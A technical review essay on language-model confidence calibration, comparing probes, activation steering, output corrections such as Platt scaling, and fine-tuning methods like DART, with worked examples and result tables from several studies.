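Steering a model's stated confidence towards a probe's estimate helps only if the activations contain a good estimate. Miao and Ungar think they do, so they treat the gap between stated confidence and accuracy as a failure to report that estimate, and use steering to close much of the gap. If they are right, light fine-tuning might also work. If the activations contain no good estimate, only new training signal, such as thousands of marked answers, or evidence from outside the model can help.

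Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 95%. Its activations may differ from those it has when it answers correctly, in which case a confidence report that reflected the difference could warn the user. But the model may represent this false belief the same way it represents true ones, and then even a perfect report of its internal state wouldn't reveal the error.

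### Probes for accuracy and for confidence

The main evidence for a reporting failure is that Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe works well on maths problems. For Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, the probe's output at layer 21 correlated at 0.80 with the measured success rate, although the prompt didn't mention confidence. A separate probe predicted the confidence the model stated when a prompt asked for a rating but no solution. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in its target and the confidence probe explained 85%.

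A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, so it defines a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between these two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

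Probes don't always work this well. On HotpotQA, the linear probe that Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR had an AUROC of only 0.55.

### What the right angle shows

A cosine near zero is weak evidence of separate representations. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which rise and fall together across questions with a correlation of 0.9. One probe uses only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between them is zero, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. In general, for weight vectors u and w, the correlation between the outputs is

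uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their numbers vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. Low values are also normal in a large space. Qwen2.5 7B's activations have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.017 of zero.

Miao and Ungar therefore compared whole sets of directions. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. The angles between the two sets were close to those between random sets. More usefully, they also tested how the directions behave on real activations:

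- The most closely related combinations of accuracy and confidence directions had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers, and never more than 0.40.
- Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of the variance it had explained.
- Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%.
- Removing a probe's own ten directions left it with almost nothing.

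The first of these tests would have revealed the 0.9 correlation in the two-number example. The tests therefore make a large hidden overlap unlikely, although the accuracy probe lost over a quarter of its explained variance at some layers.

The model's outputs would also lead us to expect this separation. If the probes for accuracy and stated confidence were perfect, their outputs would correlate exactly as strongly as accuracy and stated confidence themselves do. So when stated confidence hardly follows accuracy, good probes for the two can't be closely related. The checks confirm that the mismatch also exists inside the model, but they don't show that the model could have used the accuracy signal when it wrote its confidence.

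Miao and Ungar also compared a confidence direction with an accuracy direction, both built from averages, like their steering vector. These directions differ from the probes' weights because a probe discounts features that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for a rating and a solution in the same reply, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15, so the direction associated with high confidence pointed away from the one associated with high accuracy.

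They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates the model's confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. So the reversal must come from the different instructions or from how the model prepares to follow them. Steering confidence in the combined setting also lowered accuracy, which is a practical reason to keep the rating in a separate run.

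### Training a model to state its probe's estimate

If a model holds the information but doesn't state it, it should be able to learn to report what a probe finds in its activations. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 preprint on the Zenodo repository, tests this on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In all but Qwen 72B, linear probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95 to 99%.

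The method trains the model with LoRA to state the probe's output for each answer as its confidence. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.797. That figure comes from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not from the number the model wrote.

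The preprint attributes overconfidence to a routing problem, in which information about correctness fails to reach the token where the model states its confidence. It supports this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Patching changed confidence when applied at that token but not in the middle of the question, and it left 83% of the answers unchanged.

These results show that a model can learn to state what its probe finds, but they don't show that it already had an assessment it wasn't using. The probe learns from marked answers, so its targets contain information from the marks. LoRA also changes weights in the attention and other parts of the layers, which could let the model build a new assessment as well as report an old one. Comparing the method with LoRA training directly on the marks would show whether the probe's targets add anything. Training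 with targets from a different model's probe would test whether the information has to come from the model itself.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) offers a different kind of evidence for routing. The study tests Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, which is compared with how evenly it spreads probability over the answer options in a separate run. In the other, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand it over. Even before fine-tuning for either task, the model's stated confidence tracked its uncertainty better than chance. Fine-tuning on the decision to answer or hand over also improved stated confidence, although the training data contained no confidence numbers.

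That transfer is easier to explain if both tasks draw on the same internal signal. The signal is uncertainty among the options, not correctness, so a model that puts 99% of its probability on Sydney has almost no uncertainty to report, even if Sydney is wrong.

### How the model arrives at its confidence

Knowing when a model works out its confidence would also help explain a reporting failure. The model could do this only when asked, or it could assess the answer while writing it and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA.

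They focused on the line break straight after the answer. A token can draw only on the text before it, so at that point the model has no access to the later request for a rating. Three experiments suggest that it has already stored an assessment there:

- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying them from another high-confidence question had much less effect.
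- Replacing the activations of the answer with averages pushed the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
- With a short prompt, preventing the token just before the rating from drawing on the line break changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases. Preventing it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control.

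Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities, so the stored assessment isn't just a copy of those probabilities. Despite this extra information, the stated ratings were worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer tokens (0.75).

Miao and Ungar ask the model for a rating before it answers, so it cannot retrieve an assessment of a finished answer. The two studies may therefore concern different signals, and a model that fails to report one may still be able to report the other.

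In a later paper, Kumaran examined what the stored assessment measures by having models rate an answer, then choose whether to give it to a user or withhold it. The four models without written reasoning answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the models chose their rating from ten labelled levels, the ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. Confidence computed from token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, and it predicted the decision to withhold about as well as it predicted correctness. In four reasoning models, the ratings again predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.16.

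The gap alone doesn't prove that ratings measure willingness to commit. A model might estimate its chance of being right and withhold the answer whenever the estimate falls below some cutoff. The estimate would then predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, because it caused the decision. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token-probability confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

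He concludes that ratings contain a separate commitment signal. But a stable error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy could produce the same pattern, because it would affect both the rating and the later decision. In either case, the part of the rating not explained by token probabilities doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered a SimpleQA question. A probe for the model's later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). The correctness probe did about as well as a combination of token-probability confidence and two kinds of rating. For this model and test, the activations at that point therefore held little linearly decodable information about correctness beyond what the outputs already provided.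 The model's stated confidence could still be improved by including what the token probabilities show.

### Knowledge of the answer or difficulty of the question

A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong learns whatever in the activations correlates with correctness, which may simply be the difficulty of the question. In a hypothetical test, a model gets 90 of 100 attempts right on an easy question and 10 of 100 on a hard one. A probe assigns a 90% chance of being correct to every attempt at the easy question and 10% to every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC over all 200 attempts is 0.90, and its calibration is perfect. Among attempts at the same question, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

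Miao and Ungar's probe predicts accuracy from activations recorded before the model answers. An estimate of the problem's difficulty can be enough to calibrate a confidence rating given in advance. But someone who had never seen the model could partly predict its success from the problem's topic and length.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) show how useful information about the question can be. They trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a reasoning model specialised in predicting news events, and on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The prompts usually included news articles. The probes in the table used activations from the models' reasoning.

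| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Sarfati and colleagues describe overconfidence as a problem with how models report their confidence, more than with what they know about their own accuracy. For the specialised forecaster, however, the probe separated right from wrong forecasts no better than stated confidence did. The stated confidence was wrong only in scale. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and a correction fitted afterwards could fix this without access to activations.

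The GLM probes did discriminate better. Some of the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those cases. The probe's lead in AUROC was then 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero. The evidence that the model holds information it doesn't state is therefore stronger for GLM-4.5-Air.

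Most of the information the forecaster's probe used was available before the model began to reason. Probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, even though all ten attempts at a question have identical activations there. One likely cue is whether the articles contain the answer. The forecaster was right on 86 to 94% of questions where they did, and on 26 to 33% where they didn't. If the articles contained the answer to a tenth of the questions, and the forecaster was right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, a probe that detected only this cue would have an AUROC of about 0.62. The probe must use other cues too, but they needn't involve the particular answer.

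Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes with shuffled correctness labels, and these performed at chance. This rules out the possibility that the original probes succeeded by fitting noise. They could still be measuring question difficulty, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to difficulty as well as to correctness. Two other controls would distinguish between difficulty and correctness.

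Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question tests whether a probe that uses activations from after the answer detects more than the question's difficulty. Difficulty is then constant, so an AUROC above 0.5 must come from something about the attempt. In a related check in Kumaran's experiment, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.53 just before Gemma 4 answered and 0.66 afterwards. Most of that modest signal therefore appeared only once the model had answered.

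A probe that uses a model's activations from before the answer should be compared with a predictor that is given the question but not those activations, such as a probe on a different model. If the first probe is more accurate, that suggests self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral judged LLaMA-2's answers better than LLaMA-2 did, which is a reason to expect any such advantage to be small.

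Researchers can also adjust for difficulty statistically. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) does this in a game where models either answer a question or delegate it. The study measures how strongly each decision follows the model's uncertainty after removing the influence of surface cues to difficulty. With x for the probe's output, y for accuracy and d for difficulty, this partial correlation is

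(r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²) × (1 − r_yd²)).

The adjustment could greatly reduce a probe's correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The correlation would fall to 0.28 if the probe's output and the model's accuracy each had a correlation of 0.85 with an outside rating of difficulty, but only to 0.73 if each had a correlation of 0.50 with that rating. In the game, decisions to answer or delegate usually followed the model's uncertainty more closely than its stated confidence did, which suggests that models can act on some information they don't report.

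Even if a probe passes these controls, it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. In Gemma 3, probes could decode correctness at tokens where steering had no effect on stated confidence. To show that the information contributes to the model's own assessment, researchers also need to alter that information and see whether the model's confidence or decision changes.

### Consistent errors

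Besides judging difficulty, a model that doesn't know whether its answer is correct can estimate how consistently it would give that answer. This works well except when the model is consistently wrong. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether ten open models learn to predict their correctness or their consistency. They trained each model, with LoRA and a linear probe, to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

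Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it isn't.

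Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04, measured on stated confidence, to 0.73, measured with the probe. On medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

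The pattern mostly held across the ten models. Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn to estimate consistency from their own internal state, but accuracy from their record on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer would. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy.

The case that models hold information they fail to report is fairly strong for uncertainty. A model whose probability is spread over several answers often gives its confidence as 95% anyway, and training can get it to give a lower number. The case is weak for consistent errors, because a model can assign as much probability to a false answer as to a true one. If it always answers Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, reporting its internal state more accurately may still produce 95%. Marked answers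 to similar questions, a search result or a second model would be more likely to expose the mistake.

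## Steering, output correction and fine-tuning on the same data

Steering and fine-tuning change the model's internal computation, while Platt scaling and similar output corrections only adjust the confidence score it produces. Changing the internal computation takes more work, so it should offer something that output corrections can't, such as confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Results from different papers can't show whether it does, because the models, questions and prompts differ. Two papers from 2026 compare steering with output corrections on the same questions, and one also includes fine-tuning. Steering does worse than the best alternative in both, although neither paper tests it in its strongest form.

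### Finding the components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when its answer is wrong. They worked mainly with two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The questions came from MMLU, PopQA (14,267 factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure) and NQ-Open (3,610 questions people typed into Google). They prompted the model once for an answer and again for its confidence in that answer.

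For the search, the researchers kept only the wrong answers, replaced each with the correct one, and measured the model's confidence again. The useful cases were those where the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own mistake. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might state 95% confidence in its own answer, Sydney, but only 60% when the prompt makes it look as if it had answered Canberra. Comparing the two runs shows what changes inside the model when it is confidently wrong.

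Tracing that change to particular components requires a quantity that varies smoothly, which a written number doesn't. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the gap between the logits of high numbers, such as 80, 90 and 99, and those of low numbers, such as 0, 10 and 20, at the point where the model is about to write its confidence. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Swapping each component's output in turn would show directly how much it matters, but it takes a separate run for every component. An approximation is much cheaper:

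contribution ≈ (output after the wrong answer − output after the correct answer) × average sensitivity of the gap to that output.

Suppose a component outputs 5 after Sydney and 2 after Canberra, and each unit of output raises the gap by 0.4. Its contribution is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. The sensitivity, 0.4 here, is an average over several points between the two inputs, because the component may be saturated at either end, where a small change has no effect but a large one does.

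A small group of components, concentrated in the middle and late layers, accounted for much of the inflation. The group was fairly stable across datasets and prompt wordings. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, nine of the top ten components were the same on PopQA and NQ-Open. In the 3-billion-parameter model, rewording the request for a confidence number left six to eight of the top ten in place. Only about three of the top ten were also among the ten components that mattered most for retrieving the fact itself.

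These components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is right. If they raise confidence equally for right and wrong answers, turning them down should lower it for both. That could still improve discrimination if their effect masks a better signal from elsewhere in the model. Zhao and colleagues also searched the cases where the correct answer got higher confidence than the mistake, and the top ten components they found included none from the original group. Those components seem a better place to look for information the model has about its errors, but the steering experiments don't use them.

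To steer, they compute a vector v for each of the top ten components, which is its average output after the wrong answers minus its average output after the correct ones. They then replace the component's output h with

h − α × v,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this takes away the whole average difference. Every answer gets the same treatment, since nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. They also tried mean ablation, which overwrites each component's output with an average and so discards whatever was specific to the question.

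### Steering against four output corrections

An appendix compares both interventions with temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. All the figures are ECE.

| Method | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, NQ-Open | Llama, MMLU | Llama, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.176 | 0.507 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.245 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
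| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.245 |
| Best steering | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling beat steering in all four cases. On PopQA the difference hardly matters, because both errors are very small (0.008 and 0.020). In the other three cases, steering left roughly two and a half to six times as much error as Platt scaling. Mean ablation matched steering on PopQA but did almost nothing for Llama on MMLU.

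Zhao and colleagues present steering as a complement to the output corrections and don't claim that it beats them. They treat the drop in ECE mainly as causal evidence that the components they found affect stated confidence. The table supports that more modest claim. Editing ten components lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.020, which would be hard to explain if those components had little to do with stated confidence.

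The conditions also slightly favored steering. Zhao and colleagues fitted each correction on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. For steering, they report the best strength from a sweep over the full dataset and mention no separate data for choosing it. With thousands of questions and only about ten strengths to choose from, chance can't have improved the result much. But choosing the strength requires marked answers, so steering used labels to set the level of confidence, just as Platt scaling did. Platt scaling adjusts two numbers as finely as the data allow, while steering adjusted one in steps of 0.1. For Qwen on NQ-Open, a single step away from the best value raised ECE from 0.103 to about 0.14.

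With temperature scaling, ECE stalls near 0.30 in the first two columns, as expected from the 50% limit for a model with about 20% accuracy. When confidence is stuck at 50%, the remaining ECE is 0.50 minus the accuracy. The implied accuracies are about 20% for Llama on PopQA and Qwen on NQ-Open, and about 25% for Llama on NQ-Open. These are inferred from the ECE, not reported, but they are plausible for small models on hard factual questions. On MMLU, where the limit evidently didn't constrain the result, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE.

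In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found the same stall in 8 of 22 combinations of model and test. For example, Llama 3.2 1B got 24.8% of a set of TruthfulQA questions right, which puts the limit at 0.252. Temperature scaling stopped at 0.254, while Platt scaling reached 0.073.

The results for isotonic regression and histogram binning are harder to believe. Half of MMLU is about 7,000 answers, enough for histogram binning to estimate the accuracy in any well-filled bin to within one or two percentage points. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' results, it made Llama's calibration on MMLU worse than no correction. Shen fitted the corrections on only 200 questions per test, and isotonic regression still did about as well as Platt scaling. Its average ECE over the 22 combinations was 0.051, against 0.055 for Platt scaling. A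 coding error or a much smaller sample could explain Zhao and colleagues' figures. Either way, steering's lead over histogram binning in three of the four cases is weak evidence that steering calibrates better.

### Lower confidence or better discrimination?

Comparing Brier scores with those of a constant forecaster shows whether steering did more than lower every confidence score. The table shows the sweep for Qwen on NQ-Open, along with two constant forecasters. Both are based on the assumption that the model answers 19.6% of questions correctly, as the stalled temperature implies.

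| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.551 | 0.485 |
| Steered, α = 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Steered, α = 0.4 | 0.201 | 0.191 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Steered, α = 0.6 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
| Steered, α = 0.7 | 0.142 | 0.174 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| Always 19.6% | 0.000 | 0.158 |
| Always 0% | 0.196 | 0.196 |

At its best, steering improved the Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159, but a model that always states 19.6% confidence would score about the same. Llama's results are similar. On PopQA, the steering that gave Llama the lowest ECE has a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.159 for a constant confidence of 19.8%. On NQ-Open, the steered score is 0.199 and the constant-confidence score is 0.190. On MMLU, Llama's best steered score is 0.242, and always stating 50% would score 0.25 whatever the accuracy.

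Nearly all of the gain on the factual questions therefore came from lowering the overall level of confidence. Qwen's steered numbers seem to carry a little information about which answers are right. An ECE of 0.103 means a reliability term of at least 0.103², or about 0.011, so the resolution term must be around 0.01 to give a Brier score of 0.159. Perfect separation of right and wrong answers would give a resolution of 0.158. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering added this discrimination or the unsteered numbers already had it.

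Too much steering made calibration worse again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it disrupts other parts of the model's confidence estimate, or that the average vector fits individual answers too poorly to be scaled up much. Confidence may also simply have fallen below accuracy, but that can't fully explain Qwen's results. At α = 0.8, both its scores are slightly worse than those of a model that always states 0%, which couldn't happen if steering had lowered confidence uniformly. Some wrong answers must still have been getting high confidence after confidence in the rest had dropped too far.

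Platt scaling's result isn't impressive either. It keeps the order of the unsteered confidence numbers, which is close to random in small models. In Shen's tests of both of these 3-billion-parameter models, on science exam questions and TruthfulQA, the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.468 and 0.554. Given numbers like these, Platt scaling can do little except report the average accuracy every time. Its 0.008 on PopQA probably comes from assigning close to 20% confidence to every answer.

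Shen also tested whether the corrected numbers are good enough to act on, by looking for a confidence cut-off above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of the answers are wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations had one, and none did when the permitted error was 10%. Two of the three were strong models on the science questions, where the cut-off accepted 93% and nearly 100% of the answers. These two met the limit mainly because the models were already highly accurate. In the third case, Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, the cut-off reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but rejected more than half of the answers.

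### Steering along an ambiguity direction

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) provide a comparison with much larger models in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They start from the idea that some uncertainty comes from the question rather than the model's knowledge. For example, "John and Anna are married" may mean that they are married to each other or that each is married to someone else. A model should be less confident in its answer when it detects that a question has two readings.

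The steering vectors come from 907 pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one with a few words changed to make a single reading explicit. The model was asked whether each sentence was ambiguous, and the average difference in its activations between the two versions gives a steering vector. There is one vector for each of four kinds of ambiguity (in word meaning, in grammar, in the scope of words like "not", and in what a speaker intends), plus the average of the four. Adding such a vector should make the model behave as if the question were more ambiguous.

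Steering can lower the model's confidence in a correct answer for a false reason. In one example, the unsteered model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and correctly answered 1935, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With the vector added, it gave the same answer but lowered its confidence to 4. It explained that the title might refer to a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, but it had invented this person.

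Their main tests use multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA. On these, steering barely reduced the models' overconfidence, LoRA reduced it more, and DART, their own fine-tuning method, reduced it most. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, many of them ambiguous, to see whether the pattern held for free-form answers. The table gives the AmbigQA results. Confidence is token-probability confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not a number the model states. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. AUC-EURO, from *The ACUTE Protocol*, measures how useful the confidence is for deciding which answers to act on, compared with knowing exactly which ones are right. F1 measures word overlap between the answer and the answer key.

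| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering removed about a sixth of the calibration error, and ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA removed more than three quarters. The unmodified model matched the answer key exactly on 42.6% of the questions, so its average confidence must have been around 97%. Exact matching is strict because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the key. LoRA fine-tuning used 5,000 questions from the same collection, so the model may have learned the answer key's wording. But F1 rose far too little to explain the whole drop in calibration error.

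Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Nikas and colleagues chose the vector and its strength on separate validation questions. They chose 200%, the highest strength they tried, so stronger steering might have worked better. But the results give little evidence that the vector's meaning mattered much, since steering with ambiguity vectors beat most of 20 random directions in some settings but not in others.

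This test doesn't show steering at its best, because the vector represents ambiguity rather than confidence, and many overconfident errors occur on questions with only one reading. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, there is no particular reason to expect that making it more sensitive to double meanings would lower its confidence.

### DART: fine-tuning guided by steering vectors

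The last row of the table comes from DART, a method that Nikas and colleagues propose for building the ambiguity directions into the model's weights. It is LoRA with a different loss. Let p be the probability that the model being trained gives to the correct answer, h its activations at one chosen layer, and h₀ the original model's activations at the same place. The loss for one example is

(1 − p) × (−log p) + p × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖².

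The matrix P picks out the part of a change in activations that lies along the ambiguity directions, and I − P picks out the rest. The penalty applies only to the rest, so training can move activations freely along the ambiguity directions.

Suppose activations had three numbers and the ambiguity directions covered the first two. If training has changed them by (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), only the third change is penalized, and the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.24, almost all of it from the penalty. When the probability is 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.34, almost all of it from the low probability of the correct answer. Training therefore mostly improves the model's answers on hard examples, and on easy ones it mostly keeps activations from changing outside the ambiguity directions.

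Besides using ambiguity directions, DART differs from plain LoRA in that its loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. That alone could reduce overconfidence, because raising a probability from 0.9 towards 1 reduces the loss by less. To isolate the effect of the directions, Nikas and colleagues replaced them with random ones and kept everything else the same. Calibration error on AmbigQA was 0.136 with random directions, compared with 0.127 for plain LoRA and 0.090 for DART with the ambiguity directions. They repeated the control with 20 random sets of directions, and the ambiguity directions gave lower calibration error and higher AUC-EURO than the random average on all three tests.

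The ambiguity directions contribute only a small part of DART's improvement. Plain LoRA accounts for 0.416 of the 0.453 improvement in calibration error, and it scores 0.777 on AUC-EURO, compared with 0.778 for DART. Nikas and colleagues write that DART's success doesn't prove that the directions represent ambiguity, and they didn't compare these directions with ones for difficulty or for uncertainty in general.

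The benefits were generally smaller for stated confidence. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, that number was far worse calibrated than its token probabilities. Steering barely changed the calibration of stated confidence on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and DART raised AUC-EURO only on MMLU. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it treats any reply without a readable answer and confidence as a wrong answer at full confidence. Llama 3.1 8B produced many such replies on AmbigQA after both kinds of fine-tuning.

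### What remains after an output correction

Nikas and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling) to the outputs of every method. This is the most informative part of their study because, once every method's confidence level is corrected, any remaining advantage has to come from better separation of right and wrong answers or from changes in the answers themselves.

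All four corrections substantially reduced calibration error, including that of the unmodified model. For token-probability confidence, the gains in AUC-EURO from LoRA and DART remained after correction in the large Llama and the six other models tested. Steering's gain remained only in the large Llama. In the other six models, output correction therefore made steering's improvement redundant, but not the improvement from fine-tuning.

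Correcting the output of a model modified with LoRA or DART often worked better than applying the same correction to the unmodified model, though the gains weren't always additive. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration also reduced the calibration error of the ACUTE protocol's activation-based classifier without lowering its AUC-EURO. Developers can therefore work inside the model and also correct its output, and adding the correction requires almost no extra resources.

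Both papers steer every question with the same strength, so the result can't reflect a probe's estimate for a particular question. Miao and Ungar adjust the strength for each question, but their comparison leaves out Platt scaling and simply printing the probe's estimate. A fairer trial of steering would compare all three methods on the same questions and report AUROC as well as ECE. If the steered number were no better than the printed estimate, the only reason to steer would be to make the model's own wording match its confidence.

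### The five families side by side

The table below shows what each kind of method requires and what it can achieve. "Can improve" means that the method has led to an improvement in at least some experiments. For instance, fine-tuning a model to state how well its own samples agree worked for Llama and Ministral, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a preregistered attempt with Gemma 3 4B failed and that the method worked only with a change made afterwards.

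| Family | What it changes | Access needed | Labels needed | Cost per query | Can discrimination improve? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output correction | The reported number | Text is enough for stated confidence; some versions need logits or activations | About 30 to 100 marked answers for one or two fitted numbers, hundreds for binning | Almost none | Not from a single score; slightly with all the logits or activations | The scores already rank answers well, and future questions resemble the marked ones |
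| Prompts and repeated sampling | The request, or the number of answers counted | Text only | None | From one extra line to 20 full answers | Yes, where errors vary between samples | The model can rate itself when asked, and doesn't repeat the same error every time |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, and through them the stated number or a yes-or-no judgement | Weights, or a second open model to judge a closed one | About 1,000 to 20,000 marked answers | Little, unless a second model does the judging | Yes | The activations contain signs of correctness, and the model's knowledge doesn't change later |
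| Reinforcement learning | The weights, and usually the answers along with the confidence | Weights and a large training budget | Usually thousands of questions with answers a program can check | A longer reply if the model analyses its doubts first | Yes | The marking is reliable, and honest confidence earns the highest reward |
| Activation steering | The activations during a run, and through them the stated number | Weights | Marked answers for the probe, the vector or the strength | Little with a fixed vector; a separate run or repeated samples if the strength varies by question | Mainly through the probe or samples that set the target; little sign of it at a fixed strength | Confidence follows one direction that responds predictably, and a good target exists |

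## Whether a fix carries over and leaves answers intact

Most of the comparisons so far tested a method on questions similar to those used to fit or train it, but real users ask about other things. A developer who calibrates a model on trivia needs to know whether its confidence still reflects its accuracy on tax law, and whether the model still answers as well as before.

### Why calibration depends on the questions

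A correction might replace 95% confidence with 80% because the model got 80% of the calibration set right. On harder questions that the model gets right 40% of the time, the corrected confidence is 40 points too high.

If confidence varies between answers, the error varies too. In the simplest case, the harder questions change only how often the model is right. Right answers get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones. With accuracy a on the calibration set and a′ on the new questions, Bayes' rule gives

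new odds of being right = old odds × [a′ / (1 − a′)] / [a / (1 − a)].

Going from 80% to 40% divides the odds by 6. An answer with a corrected confidence of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. Confidences of 80% and 50% should fall to 40% and 14%. AUROC doesn't change, and a new intercept in Platt scaling is enough to repair the calibration. The damage is worse if the model has firmly learned falsehoods about the new subject, because wrong answers then get high scores and no new intercept can separate them from the right ones.

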